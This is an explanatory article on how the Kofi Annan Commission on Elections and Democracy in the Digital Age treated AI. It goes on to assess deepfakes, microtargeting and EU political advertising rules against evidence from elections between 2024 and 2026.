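# The Kofi Annan Commission on AI, Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in Elections

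## The commission and the place of AI in its work

The Kofi Annan Commission on Elections and Democracy in the Digital Age was a panel of former heads of government, election specialists, academics and technologists that spent 2019 examining how the internet and social media affect elections. Kofi Annan, a former Secretary-General of the United Nations, convened it in 2018. Its final report, *Protecting Electoral Integrity in the Digital Age* (2020), contains 13 recommendations for governments, platforms, political parties and election authorities. It covers AI only briefly. An earlier paper by one commissioner, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, discusses deepfakes at greater length.

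### Origins, members and funding

Annan had mediated in Kenya after the flawed election of 2007, when violence killed more than 1,200 people and displaced over 600,000. His foundation had already run one commission on elections, in 2012, under the Stanford political scientist Stephen Stedman. "We did not anticipate the role that social media would come to play," Stedman said of that effort in *FSI scholars join high-level commission on democracy in the digital age*, a notice from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. According to O'Brien's *Elections and Democracy in a Digital Age*, Annan announced a new commission at the Munich Security Conference in February 2018. In May he went to Stanford to recruit members. He died in August, before the work began, and the commission launched at Stanford the following January, as the Taipei Times (2019) reported.

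Laura Chinchilla, a former president of Costa Rica, chaired the commission, and Yves Leterme, a former prime minister of Belgium, was vice-chair. The membership list has twelve names, but one is Annan's, so eleven people did the work. They included two more former presidents, Toomas Hendrik Ilves of Estonia and Ernesto Zedillo of Mexico. Three members had close experience of technology companies or technology policy. Alex Stamos had been Facebook's chief security officer, Megan Smith had been chief technology officer of the United States, and Persily led Social Science One, a project to give academics access to Facebook data. The list shows no affiliations in AI research.

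Stedman, as secretary-general, supervised the research and helped draft the final report. Two doctoral students, Laura Jakli of Berkeley and Samantha Bradshaw of the Oxford Internet Institute, also did much of the drafting. The commissioners consulted experts and officials in Brazil, Mexico, Kenya, Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and India, and met the European Commission and people from the internet industry. Some of what they heard contrasted with the prevailing mood in Europe and America. In *The Impact of Digital on Elections and Democracy in West Africa*, Leterme quoted a television executive from Benin: "People don't trust governments; they trust Facebook."

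Facebook was also one of the funders, along with the Austrian government, the Open Society Foundation, the United Nations Foundation, William H. Draper III and Twitter. Before the launch, the Kofi Annan Foundation stated on its web page *The Kofi Annan Commission on Elections and Democracy in the Digital Age* that funders had no say in the findings and that none of them sat on the commission. In their acknowledgements, the commissioners listed the donors without the amounts they gave, and also wrote that the mix of donors had not compromised their independence.

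The arrangement seems to have drawn little published criticism, though it is open to it because two companies whose conduct was under study helped pay for the study, and two commissioners had working ties to one of them. The Kofi Annan Commission still accused the large platforms of letting hate speech go viral, denying evidence of harm and running smear campaigns against critics, and it wanted governments to force them to share data. Stedman was blunter in Stanford FSI's *Stanford Experts Publish Recommendations to Safeguard Democratic Elections Around the World*, where he attacked Facebook for accepting political ads that contain plain lies. This criticism does not prove that the commission was independent, but it is hard to find a passage that treats the sponsors leniently.

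### The documents

Persily wrote *The Internet's Challenge to Democracy* as a framing paper for the commission as it began work. He identified six features of online communication that strain democracy: speed, reliance on virality, anonymity, the clustering of like-minded people, the market power of Google and Facebook, and the loss of national control over who takes part in a campaign. He then sorted possible reforms into seven types and closed with a chapter on emerging problems. That chapter has a section on deepfakes, alongside encrypted messaging, voice assistants and election interference for hire.

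The paper was a starting point, and the other commissioners did not sign it. They borrowed its list of the internet's distinctive properties for their opening chapter, crediting Persily, but left out market power.

The commission also ordered regional studies. Pablo Boczkowski, Eugenia Mitchelstein and Mora Matassi wrote on Latin America, and Tanja Bosch, Chipo Dendere and Admire Mare wrote on Africa. The commission used the two papers as evidence that social media tends to amplify existing political patterns, and that it makes people modestly more likely to vote and join movements. It did not cite either paper on AI.

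The final report came out in Davos on 23 January 2020, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Africa* (2020). It has a chapter on each of five problems: polarization, hate speech, disinformation, political advertising and foreign interference. A later Kofi Annan Foundation page lists four challenges and dates the report to late 2019. Of the report's 13 recommendations, two concern the capacity of election authorities and civil society, five concern norms of conduct, three are for public authorities and three are for platforms.

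### Terms, and what AI could do

The commission joined a debate with specialized terms that overlap. Every deepfake is synthetic media, for instance, and both deepfakes and shallow fakes can be used as disinformation.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media | Images, audio, video or text that someone has made or altered with AI | A campaign poster showing a crowd that an image generator produced |
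| Deepfake | Synthetic video, audio or imagery that shows a real person doing or saying what they did not do or say | A celebrity's face on the body of a pornographic film actress, an early use that Persily mentioned |
| Shallow fake, or cheapfake | Footage or an image that someone has altered or miscaptioned by ordinary means, without AI | The edited video that made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, seem drunk |
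| Disinformation | False or misleading information that people spread on purpose | The 2016 "Pizzagate" story, which falsely tied Hillary Clinton to a pedophile ring in a Washington pizzeria |
| Microtargeting | Sending different political messages to small groups of voters chosen from personal data | A campaign gives Facebook a list of email addresses and shows an ad only to those people |
| Algorithmic amplification | The extra reach that a platform's ranking or recommendation system gives to some content | A newsfeed lifts a post toward the top because many users have already shared it |
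| Automated account, or bot | A social media account that software runs | Bots that helped to spread the hashtag #ArrestMariaRessa against a Filipino journalist |

In 2019, simple face-swapping code was already online, but a convincing deepfake took a long time to make and was hard to keep from being detected. By 2024, the public had text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E. Both were among the tools of concern in the Kofi Annan Foundation's *GenAI at the Ballot Box*, a study of that year's European Parliament elections. IVADO's *AI in the Ballot Box* (2025) cites a Digital Forensic Research Lab count showing that local politicians in Brazil and their supporters used AI to make images, audio or video at least 75 times in the six months before the October 2024 vote.

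### How much of the final report concerns AI

AI has a very small place in the Kofi Annan Commission's work, if the term covers only what the commissioners themselves called AI. In the disinformation chapter, they wrote that techniques of deception would evolve along with AI and data analytics. They cited the Pelosi video as an example of existing techniques and added one sentence on deepfakes, which "might further change the digital information landscape." Among the recommendations, deepfakes appear only in Recommendation 3, on candidates renouncing deceptive practices. In the advertising chapter, the commissioners noted that machine learning helps advertisers test and refine their messages, sometimes through hundreds of versions of a single ad. They discussed AI most fully as a tool for moderating content.

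Ranking and recommendation systems are a borderline case of AI. The commissioners discussed them at some length in the chapters on polarization and disinformation, but called them "algorithms" and treated them mainly as a means of holding attention and selling ads. If these systems count as AI, the final report contains rather more about AI, though still no chapter on it.

The commissioners gave no reason for reducing Persily's section on deepfakes to a sentence. One plausible reason is that Persily reported in it that most people in the industry thought ordinary manipulation was the greater threat for the time being. The commission had also set out to deal with social media as it was then in use, and the press covered its findings in those terms. When Ilves and Stamos presented the findings in Munich in February 2020, *Study* (von Hein, 2020), a report for Deutsche Welle, covered fake accounts,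 opaque advertising and Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that misused Facebook data, but did not mention AI. The Kofi Annan Foundation has since partly addressed this gap. Its *Elections & Democracy in the Digital Age* lists the study of AI's effect on elections among its follow-up projects.

### AI as a moderation tool

The commission's chapter on hate speech discusses the software that platforms were already using, alongside human moderators, to ban accounts and to delete or demote posts. Its first objection was that such software needs a definition separating hate speech from merely offensive speech, which the commissioners thought nearly impossible to write. Even with a working definition, natural language varies so much that automatic detection is "imprecise and inconsistent". The difficulty grows when a country's leaders use the wordplay and open racism that the software is supposed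 to catch.

The Kofi Annan Commission's second objection was that AI-based moderation had particular limits in the Global South and wherever English is not the main language. It added that human moderators in Silicon Valley were not a good substitute, since they often lacked the political or religious knowledge to judge posts from distant countries. Its gravest example of what could follow from unchecked hate speech was Myanmar, where government operatives flooded Facebook with calls for the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya, which contributed to the flight of some 700,000 people. The commission gave no error rates for any language to support its claim that AI moderation performs poorly outside English.

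The third objection was bias. The commissioners argued that algorithms carry the values of the people who build and use them, and that a growing body of research had shown that this leads to inconsistent and often discriminatory automated decisions. They may well be right, but they did not document the claim. The endnote's only source is an audit of whether YouTube's recommendations lead viewers toward radical videos, not of whether moderation software treats groups of users unequally. Elsewhere the commissioners cited the same audit as one side of an unsettled dispute.

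Their remedy was for software to flag posts that might threaten an election and for people to decide what to do about them before they spread too far, as part of an early warning system. The commissioners therefore wanted platforms to hire more experts who speak the local language and know the local culture. They also asked companies to spend more on automated moderation and translation, so that users everywhere would get the same standard of protection. For the longer run, they wanted a more diverse engineering workforce and pointed to programs such as Girls Who Code, which teaches programming to girls.

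Persily had also noted in the framing paper that a company may be unable to explain its machine-learning filter's rules in ordinary language, because the filter derives them from a changing set of training examples. That makes it hard to argue an appeal against a deletion. He also warned that AI built to suppress speech dangerous to democracy could be used just as well to suppress speech dangerous to a regime. The commission left this second warning out of its discussion of moderation software. Its concern about censorship there was with laws, particularly Russia's and Venezuela's copies of a German statute requiring platforms to remove illegal posts quickly.

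Encryption is a further gap in the commission's moderation proposals, which assume that platforms can see their users' content. WhatsApp dominates messaging in much of the developing world, but its owner cannot read the messages users send one another, so even reviewers fluent in Portuguese or Hindi could not moderate them. The commissioners cited studies of false and divisive images on WhatsApp in Brazil and India, and Persily devoted a section to encrypted services.

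### The general thesis

The Kofi Annan Commission's view of deepfakes, and of every other digital threat, depends on its broader conclusion that social media did not create large-scale political polarization but "exacerbates and intensifies it". The commission was referring to affective polarization, the dislike and distrust that supporters of one party feel toward those of another.

Most of the evidence is about timing. Polarization in the United States has risen since the 1970s. Partisan cable television and talk radio were contributing to it before most people had internet access, and in 1987 the country dropped the Fairness Doctrine, which had required broadcasters to give controversial issues balanced coverage. Surveys over three decades also show confidence in parliaments falling in most regions except Asia and Oceania.

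This argument shows only that Facebook did not start a polarization trend that began in the 1970s. Facebook could still have intensified the trend and so caused some of the polarization. The commissioners knew that they could not measure this effect. They complained that platforms had withheld the data needed to judge several of the most common accusations, including that recommendation systems radicalize their users.

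The commission therefore considered a country vulnerable when it already has deep polarization, low trust in the press and strongly partisan media. Disinformation and hate speech can weaken what the commission called mutual security, the shared belief that whoever loses an election will be free to contest the next one. They can persuade each side that the other no longer accepts this rule, which makes losing look permanent and cheating or violence more tempting. Stedman told Stanford FSI that this can wreck an election without altering the vote count.

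Many newer democracies in the Global South meet all the conditions, and some also have a history of electoral violence. The commissioners therefore expected elections there to be the main targets "for the foreseeable future". In a Kofi Annan Foundation statement, Chinchilla presented the focus on the Global South as the commission's distinctive contribution and contrasted it with the usual attention to Western countries.

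The reasoning is sensible, but it is an inference. To link polarization to vulnerability, the commissioners cited a study comparing four Western democracies, and they acknowledged that most research on social media came from the United States and Europe. The distinction between old and new democracies also has exceptions. On the measure of affective polarization they used, the United States ranked 98th of 178 countries, close to India at 102nd and far from Norway, which ranked first.

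The commissioners did not apply the thesis to synthetic media, but if they were right, the same deepfake should do more harm in a bitterly divided country where people distrust the press than in Norway, and better technology alone should not be enough to upset an election.

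## Deepfakes and other synthetic media

### What Persily and the commission expected

In the framing paper, Persily began with the obvious danger that a deepfake can make voters believe a politician said something damaging, or that an event in a war took place when it did not. He thought the harm to genuine footage would be worse. Once fakes are common, anyone caught on camera can call the recording fake, and viewers who want to believe the denial have an excuse to do so. His example was the *Access Hollywood* tape, in which Donald Trump boasted of groping women. Months after its release, Trump suggested it was fake. That lie failed because the tape and other people on it contradicted him, but Persily expected such denials to work better once politicians often had good reason to make them.

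Persily was less worried about deepfakes in the short run and thought shallow fakes, which can be made without AI, were the bigger problem. The White House press secretary had recently tweeted a video of a CNN reporter that had been sped up to make him seem to chop at the arm of a staff member reaching for his microphone. But Persily also cited experts who thought that real and artificial video might become impossible to tell apart "in the next five years or so", which meant around 2024. Viewers would then depend on nonpartisan news organizations to vouch for the video they showed.

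The final report's single sentence on deepfakes is too vague to be wrong. Only Persily made forecasts that the elections of 2024 could test.

### Counting deepfakes in 2024

*The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a research body based in Switzerland, gives the widest count. It covers 215 incidents in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. Four-fifths of those countries had at least one incident. Candidates and parties produced a quarter of the incidents and foreign actors produced a fifth, while nearly half had no known source.

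IPIE's researchers worked from media reports, which a scientific panel then vetted. They classed 69% of incidents as harmful, but in its press release IPIE described these as "portrayed as having a harmful role", so the label seems to reflect how the media covered them. The true share is probably lower, because reporters are more likely to write about a fake than about a candidate's AI-translated speech. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* also misdescribes the total as 215 instances of deepfake disinformation. IPIE counted every reported political use of generative AI, including honest ones.

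For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in December 2024, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in a database kept by the magazine WIRED. They judged that 39 of the 78 were not intended to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI avatars on screen to avoid government reprisals. Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams that used a politician's face. The other 35 were attempts to deceive people about politics, and the researchers estimated that each could have been reproduced for no more than a few hundred dollars with a photo editor or a voice actor.

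These totals depend heavily on who counts and what they count. Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, collected 231 deepfakes about the American presidential race alone, more than IPIE found in 50 countries. They counted individual items, most of them still images, drawn from fact-checkers, an existing database and Google alerts. They began with 414 items and discarded some, including 59 that were no longer online. Nearly two-thirds of the final 231 appeared on just six days in mid-August. The researchers connected the spike with campaign events, and the Democratic convention opened that week. But Elon Musk's company xAI added an image generator to its Grok chatbot on 13 August, the day before the spike began, and this may explain more of the increase.

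The share of misleading or viral content that came from AI is more informative than the total amount of AI content. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a review of research on AI and elections, gathers several estimates of this share.

| Where | Material examined | Share made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content that professional fact-checkers reviewed | 1.9% |
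| United States | Election misinformation documented by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers had rated | Under 1% |
| Logically Facts, a fact-checking organization | Its own 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |

Meta supplied the figure for its own platforms. Like the others, it leaves out content that fact-checkers never reviewed. Still, the estimates all fall in the same low range, even though they come from different countries and use different methods. Persily was right about shallow fakes. In India, somebody cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. In the American campaign, the News Literacy Project counted seven times as many shallow fakes as pieces of AI-made content.

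These numbers cover only deepfakes that somebody noticed. They miss any that were good enough to pass without comment, and most of those that people shared in private chats. A clip that ten people saw also counts the same as one that a million saw. In Slovakia, a fake recording in which a pro-European candidate seemed to be committing electoral fraud went viral two days before the 2023 election. Any database would count it once, yet it fits Persily's warning in the same paper about lies that arrive too late for a rebuttal. The candidate lost. Researchers who studied the case pointed to distrust of institutions and pro-Russian feeling that long predated the clip, but nobody can say how many votes it changed.

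Simon and Altay concluded that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtler ones. They reasoned that mass persuasion is hard by any means. A meta-analysis of 40 field experiments put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choices in general elections at zero. They also argued that people accept false stories that fit what they already think, however crude the forgery. Simon had argued against alarm in 2023, as had Kapoor and Narayanan, so none of them is a neutral judge. Simon and Altay's conclusion looks sound for national results. Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* reports that another group of researchers found no conclusive evidence of a changed outcome in any major election of 2024. In Romania's presidential vote, which a court annulled that December, the main issue was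 promotion through TikTok rather than deepfakes. The evidence is less reassuring for small or very close races, where an effect too slight to show up in national data could still matter.

Persily had also pictured AI video mainly as something that passes for real, but much of what campaigns made in 2024 was not meant to look real. Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, won Indonesia's presidency with the help of AI-generated cartoons that made him look cuddly. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation from Simon and Altay's for why campaigns held back from outright deception when the tools allowed it. It argues that influencers, consultants and other creators kept their use of AI obvious or flattering because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations. If that is right, the calm of 2024 depended on a social norm, which could change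 much faster than voters' psychology.

Persily's experts were close on timing. The Munich Security Conference observed in 2024 that the best AI-generated text, audio, images and video "can now seem indistinguishable" from genuine material. Many election fakes that year were far less convincing than the best. South African researchers found only a handful of AI-made videos, and most were easy to spot.

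### The New Hampshire robocall

The best-known American case of 2024 was an audio fake. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January, voters received calls in which a voice like Joe Biden's told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips, had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording with commercial voice-cloning software. State officials estimated that the calls went to 5,000 to 25,000 people. Biden, whose name was not on the ballot, won easily on write-in votes.

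The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million under existing rules on robocalls, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. Kramer said that he had meant the call as a warning about AI, and his lawyers argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it.

Kapoor and Narayanan played the episode down. They wrote that a human impersonator could have recorded the same message, and that it could work only on someone who believed the president was phoning in person to discourage them from voting. They have a point about the technology, but an impersonator has to be found and persuaded to take part, and can later testify. Software avoids most of these difficulties, and for $150 it let anyone with a list of phone numbers fake the president's voice. The way the call was distributed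 limited the damage. Thousands of strangers received it, some of them told reporters and officials at once, and the regulator already had powers over the phone network. A fake that spreads among friends on an encrypted service would face none of these obstacles.

### Denying real footage

Persily considered the loss of trust in real video a greater danger than any single fake, and this is the hardest of his forecasts to judge. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit people gain by dismissing real evidence as fake. The clearest attempt to exploit it in 2024 came in August, when Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent the crowd at a rally at Detroit's airport. Thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it, so the claim failed for the same reason as his denial of the *Access Hollywood* tape. A recording of a private conversation, with one source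 and no other witnesses, would be much easier to deny.

Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the tactic in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real political scandals, then read a response in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. The denials won back some support when participants had read about the scandal in text, but did little when they had watched it on video. This is a problem for Persily's argument, which is about video. However, the experiments took place before convincing AI video was easy to make, so the result might not hold now.

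There is some evidence of a more general loss of trust. Simon and Altay describe a small German experiment in which people who had seen a deepfake trusted all media less afterwards, even once they knew the clip was fake. Participants saw one short video, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted. Simon and Altay found no systematic research showing that "it's just AI" had worked as a defense on a large scale. They expect people to become more selective about their sources rather than doubtful of everything, and observe that people take a shaky phone video seriously if the BBC shows it. Persily had similarly hoped that news organizations would vouch for footage. Relying on trusted outlets helps little in the countries that most worried the commission, where many voters trust no broadcaster.

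### Sexualized deepfakes

The commission listed "deep nudes", AI-made images that show a real person naked, among the practices that candidates should renounce, but did not explain the term or discuss the harm. Persily mentioned pornography only as the first industry to adopt deepfakes. Neither connected sexual deepfakes with women in politics.

International IDEA (2025), an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, studied the 2024 elections in Brazil and Mexico and found that people used AI to amplify gender-based political violence. Demeaning and non-consensual content disproportionately targeted women and LGBTQIA+ candidates. In the United States, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, reported in December 2024 that it had found more than 35,000 mentions of sexual deepfakes of members of Congress on websites that carry such material. The deepfakes depicted 26 members,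 25 of them women.

The reassuring assessments of 2024 mostly leave out sexual deepfakes. Kapoor and Narayanan expressly set non-consensual imagery aside as a separate danger. Estimates of AI's share of misinformation are a poor measure of this harm, because a sexual deepfake humiliates the woman it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake. It may also deter her, or others watching, from public life, and polls and vote counts do not show who decided not to stand. The argument that deepfakes did little harm in 2024 therefore covers their effect on voters' beliefs but not on people's willingness to run for office.

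### Pledges by candidates and companies

In Recommendation 3, the Kofi Annan Commission endorsed a call by the Transatlantic Commission on Election Integrity, a group of politicians and other public figures, for candidates and parties to sign pledges against deceptive digital campaigning. Signatories would promise not to use stolen data, fabricated material, or manipulated imagery "such as shallow fakes, deep fakes, and deep nudes", and not to collude with foreign governments. Elsewhere in its final report, the Kofi Annan Commission proposed that platforms enforce the pledge by selling political advertising only to signatories and using the pledge as the standard for accepting or refusing each ad.

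The commissioners modelled their pledge on digital conduct on Nigeria's Abuja Accord, which they called a clear success. More than 800 people had died around Nigeria's 2011 election. Before the 2015 election, Annan went to Abuja and watched the presidential candidates promise to avoid campaigning that could incite religious or ethnic violence. But the accord had a National Peace Committee to monitor it, the backing of Christian and Muslim leaders, and two main contenders who could each see whether the other was keeping to it. A general pledge about digital conduct has none of these, and it does not bind the outside groups that make many of the harshest ads. No large platform adopted the idea of selling ads only to signatories.

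The most prominent promise came from twenty technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, they signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They undertook to develop ways of detecting and labeling such material and to respond when it appeared on their services, but they did not promise to ban it. The accord was voluntary, with no penalties and no independent auditor, so a company could comply while doing very little. Meta's figure of under 1% does not show whether safeguards worked, because the threat may have been small to begin with.

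The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. Detection had been one of the main aims of the accord, which had expired by then.

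### The elections of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed the front-runner, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She won by a wide margin. The same month, the US Senate Republicans' campaign committee released a deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, speaking a line he had given a reporter in a real interview. Like the typical fakes of 2024, the Irish bulletin was an anonymous hoax released close to polling day, and it had no visible effect on the result. The Schumer video, which a national party made and put its name to, was an early example of what followed.

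American campaigns had been cautious until then. PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study in which campaigns and other political actors were wary of generative AI because they feared how the press and public would react. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought that the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery had since made the practice seem normal. *Generative Propaganda* would lead one to expect this change.

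Spending on political ads made or enhanced with AI rose quickly during the 2026 US midterm campaign. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had identified at least $19.7 million in such spending by late May 2026 (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). By 11 October it had found 220 such ads and $137 million in spending, according to *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026). After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the total at more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle, with 90% of the ads coming from Republican-affiliated groups.

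The multiple sounds more dramatic than it is, since it implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such ads in 2024. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026) records that spending on political ads of every kind had passed $7 billion before election day. The AI share was therefore a little under 3%. That share is probably too low, because the researchers found the ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and their own viewing, and in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) they called their running total an undercount. The total also combines very different kinds of ads, including some that no voter could have mistaken for real footage, such as one in the race for governor of New York that showed a Tooth Fairy who could no longer afford to pay children.

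Others showed real opponents in invented scenes or speaking invented words. In Texas, Ken Paxton's Senate campaign showed the Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible with crayon and reciting a mock scripture about six genders. In Michigan, an outside group showed the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game that included a "Death to America" card. The ad carried spoken and written AI disclosures, and the group defended it as based on statements by El-Sayed and people around him. In Georgia, a series of ads showed Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments. The ads did not disclose their use of AI, and state law did not require them to. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, cites a finding that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. Four states prohibited some uses of deepfakes in political ads and another 27 required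 disclosure, but no federal law specifically addressed them.

The pattern of 2024 did not hold in the United States. Major campaigns and their allies, whom the Commission had asked in Recommendation 3 to renounce deepfakes, made them an ordinary tool of attack. Research on political advertising gives reason to doubt that the ads changed many votes, but an ad can deceive people without changing how they vote. Labels may not prevent this, because a viewer who knows that AI made the picture of El-Sayed's board game may still believe that it illustrates something true.

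Foreign operators were also active, mostly using text. In October OpenAI reported stopping an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated news stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some outlets had published them. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described weakening cooperation between the US federal government and its state and industry partners in the weeks before the midterms.

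## Microtargeting and AI assistants

### How microtargeting works

The Kofi Annan Commission wrote much more about microtargeting than about deepfakes, and its account of how microtargeting works largely matches the one in Persily's framing paper. A campaign starts with personal data. Platforms and data firms hold records of what people search for, whom they know and what they buy, and the campaign has its own lists, such as the email addresses of past donors. When the campaign gives Facebook such a list, the matching accounts become a "custom audience" for its ads.

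Facebook can also search for users who resemble the people on the list in age, education, interests or political views. A campaign that knows a few thousand supporters can use this "lookalike audience" to reach many other likely supporters whose names it doesn't have.

Advertisers then run many versions of the same ad, changing the picture, the headline or the opening line, and record which versions people click on or share. Machine-learning software identifies which versions work with each group, and the advertisers make more like them.

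The advertiser chooses an audience, but the platform's software selects who within it sees the ad. *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), a European Union law on political advertising, notes in its preamble that the outcome can differ from what the sponsor intended.

### Harms, benefits and Cambridge Analytica

The commissioners worried most about secrecy. A candidate could promise landlords an end to rent control and assure tenants that it will stay, and neither group would know about the other's ad. Opponents and reporters cannot answer a claim they never see. Campaigns can also use the same tools to keep people from voting. Persily wrote that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign sent discouraging messages, some racially tinged, to potential supporters of Hillary Clinton.

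The Kofi Annan Commission saw another use of microtargeting in the work of Russia's Internet Research Agency. The agency spent over $100,000 on Facebook ads around the 2016 US election, mostly about divisive issues such as immigration and gun rights, and sometimes argued both sides. The ads also built an audience that the agency could later reach without paying.

The commissioners acknowledged that microtargeting has benefits. Digital ads often cost far less than television or radio, which helps poorer candidates, especially in local races. Like direct mail and phone lists before it, targeting saves candidates from paying to reach people who cannot vote for them. Online appeals also raise large sums from small donors. Persily recalled that commentators had admired Barack Obama's 2008 and 2012 campaigns for much the same methods. Opinion probably changed after 2016 partly because Donald Trump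 won.

Concern about microtargeting owes much to Cambridge Analytica. A researcher at Cambridge University gathered Facebook data through personality surveys and passed it to the consultancy, which later worked for Trump. The firm promised "psychographic profiling", which meant inferring voters' personalities and writing ads to suit them. The Kofi Annan Commission judged that the effectiveness of these techniques had been "largely overstated", and treated the firm mainly as a sign that election manipulation had become a business. Persily agreed that the firm was "more bark than bite", but believed that others had since perfected what it promised. Later experiments give little support to his claim about other firms.

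### Recommendations 8 and 11 in EU law

The commissioners addressed Recommendation 8 to public authorities and Recommendation 11 to platforms. The hardest item was the first, a legal definition of political advertising, because businesses also run ads that touch on politics. A razor company had run an ad about sexual harassment, a beer company had run one that spoke well of immigration, and newspapers pay to promote their own political reporting. A definition limited to ads about candidates would exclude these, but it would also miss most of the ads the Russians bought. In 2019 Twitter, Google and Facebook each defined political advertising differently, and the Kofi Annan Commission thought that companies should not be defining it at all.

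The EU has since enacted a good part of the two recommendations.

| What the commissioners proposed | What the EU did |
|---|---|
| Define political advertising in law | Adopted a definition covering ads by or for political actors, and any message "liable and designed" to influence a vote or legislation |
| Make public the buyer, the amount spent, the targeting criteria and the ad itself | Required a label and a detailed notice on each ad, and a public repository for online ads |
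| Set a minimum audience size (they gave no figure) | Set none |
| Stop digital political ads at least 48 hours before a vote | Left the matter to member states |
| Let users opt in to or out of political ads | Required explicit consent before anyone targets a person with political ads using personal data |
| Name the human beings who fund an ad | Required the name of the sponsor and of whoever ultimately controls it, which may be an organization |

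National rules on pausing political advertising before elections vary widely. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026), a study of more than 110,000 ads from the 2024 European elections, excluded France and Portugal because France bans political advertising for 12 weeks before a vote and Portugal bans it for two.

The European Union's rules on targeting went further than the commissioners had asked. An advertiser may use personal data only if it came from the person concerned and that person separately agreed to its use for political ads. Profiling based on political opinions or other sensitive data is illegal even with consent. These conditions appear to rule out uploading a list bought from a data broker or using a lookalike audience that relies on political views. They also make a minimum audience size less urgent, since most methods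 of finding a tiny group of persuadable voters are already unlawful. Advertisers must also disclose whether they used AI to target or deliver an ad.

### Google and Meta withdraw

The rules took full effect on 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. By then the two largest sellers of online political ads in the EU had left the market.

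Google was the first to decide to stop selling political ads in the EU. Kroeber-Riel (2024) explained in *An update on political advertising in the European Union* that the EU's definition could cover so many issues that Google would struggle to identify the ads reliably, and that the company lacked dependable data on every local election in 27 countries. Google had already stopped selling political ads in France, Canada and Brazil because of earlier rules. Yet Google's *September update to the platforms program policies* (2025) adopted the same EU definition as the test for which ads to refuse. This weakens Google's complaint about the definition but doesn't refute it, because mistakenly refusing a harmless ad costs Google much less than breaking the law by accepting a political one.

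Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) focused more on the company's business. It called the limits on targeting a threat to "the principles of personalized advertising". Meta stopped delivering political ads in the EU on 6 October, though politicians could still post for free. Axios' *Meta will no longer accept political, election or issue ads in EU* (2025) noted that campaigns and advocacy groups would find it much harder to place ads online. Most political ads were disappearing when the EU made them transparent, and the European Commission launched a pilot of the public repository only in October 2026.

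Hungary's election of April 2026 was an early test of the ban. Political Capital, a Hungarian research institute, found in *Political campaigning on social media in the "post-reality" and post-advertisement era* (2026) that the ruling party, Fidesz, and its affiliates had spent €9.2 million on Google and Meta ads in the first nine months of 2025, 87% of all political spending on the two platforms in Hungary. Most of the ads disappeared after the ban, but some got through, particularly those with AI-generated video. In one, a cartoon fox warned riverside animals about a property tax that the opposition would supposedly impose.

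Meta usually removed such ads one at a time and let the advertiser continue. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* tracked a Facebook page that ran 121 ads for five AI-generated videos. After a removal, the operators nearly always republished the same material by the next day. Tech Policy Press' *EU political ad rules leave elections open to foreign manipulation* described a candidate in Cyprus who was still running ads after 19 violations. Hungary had no working authority to enforce the new rules during the campaign.

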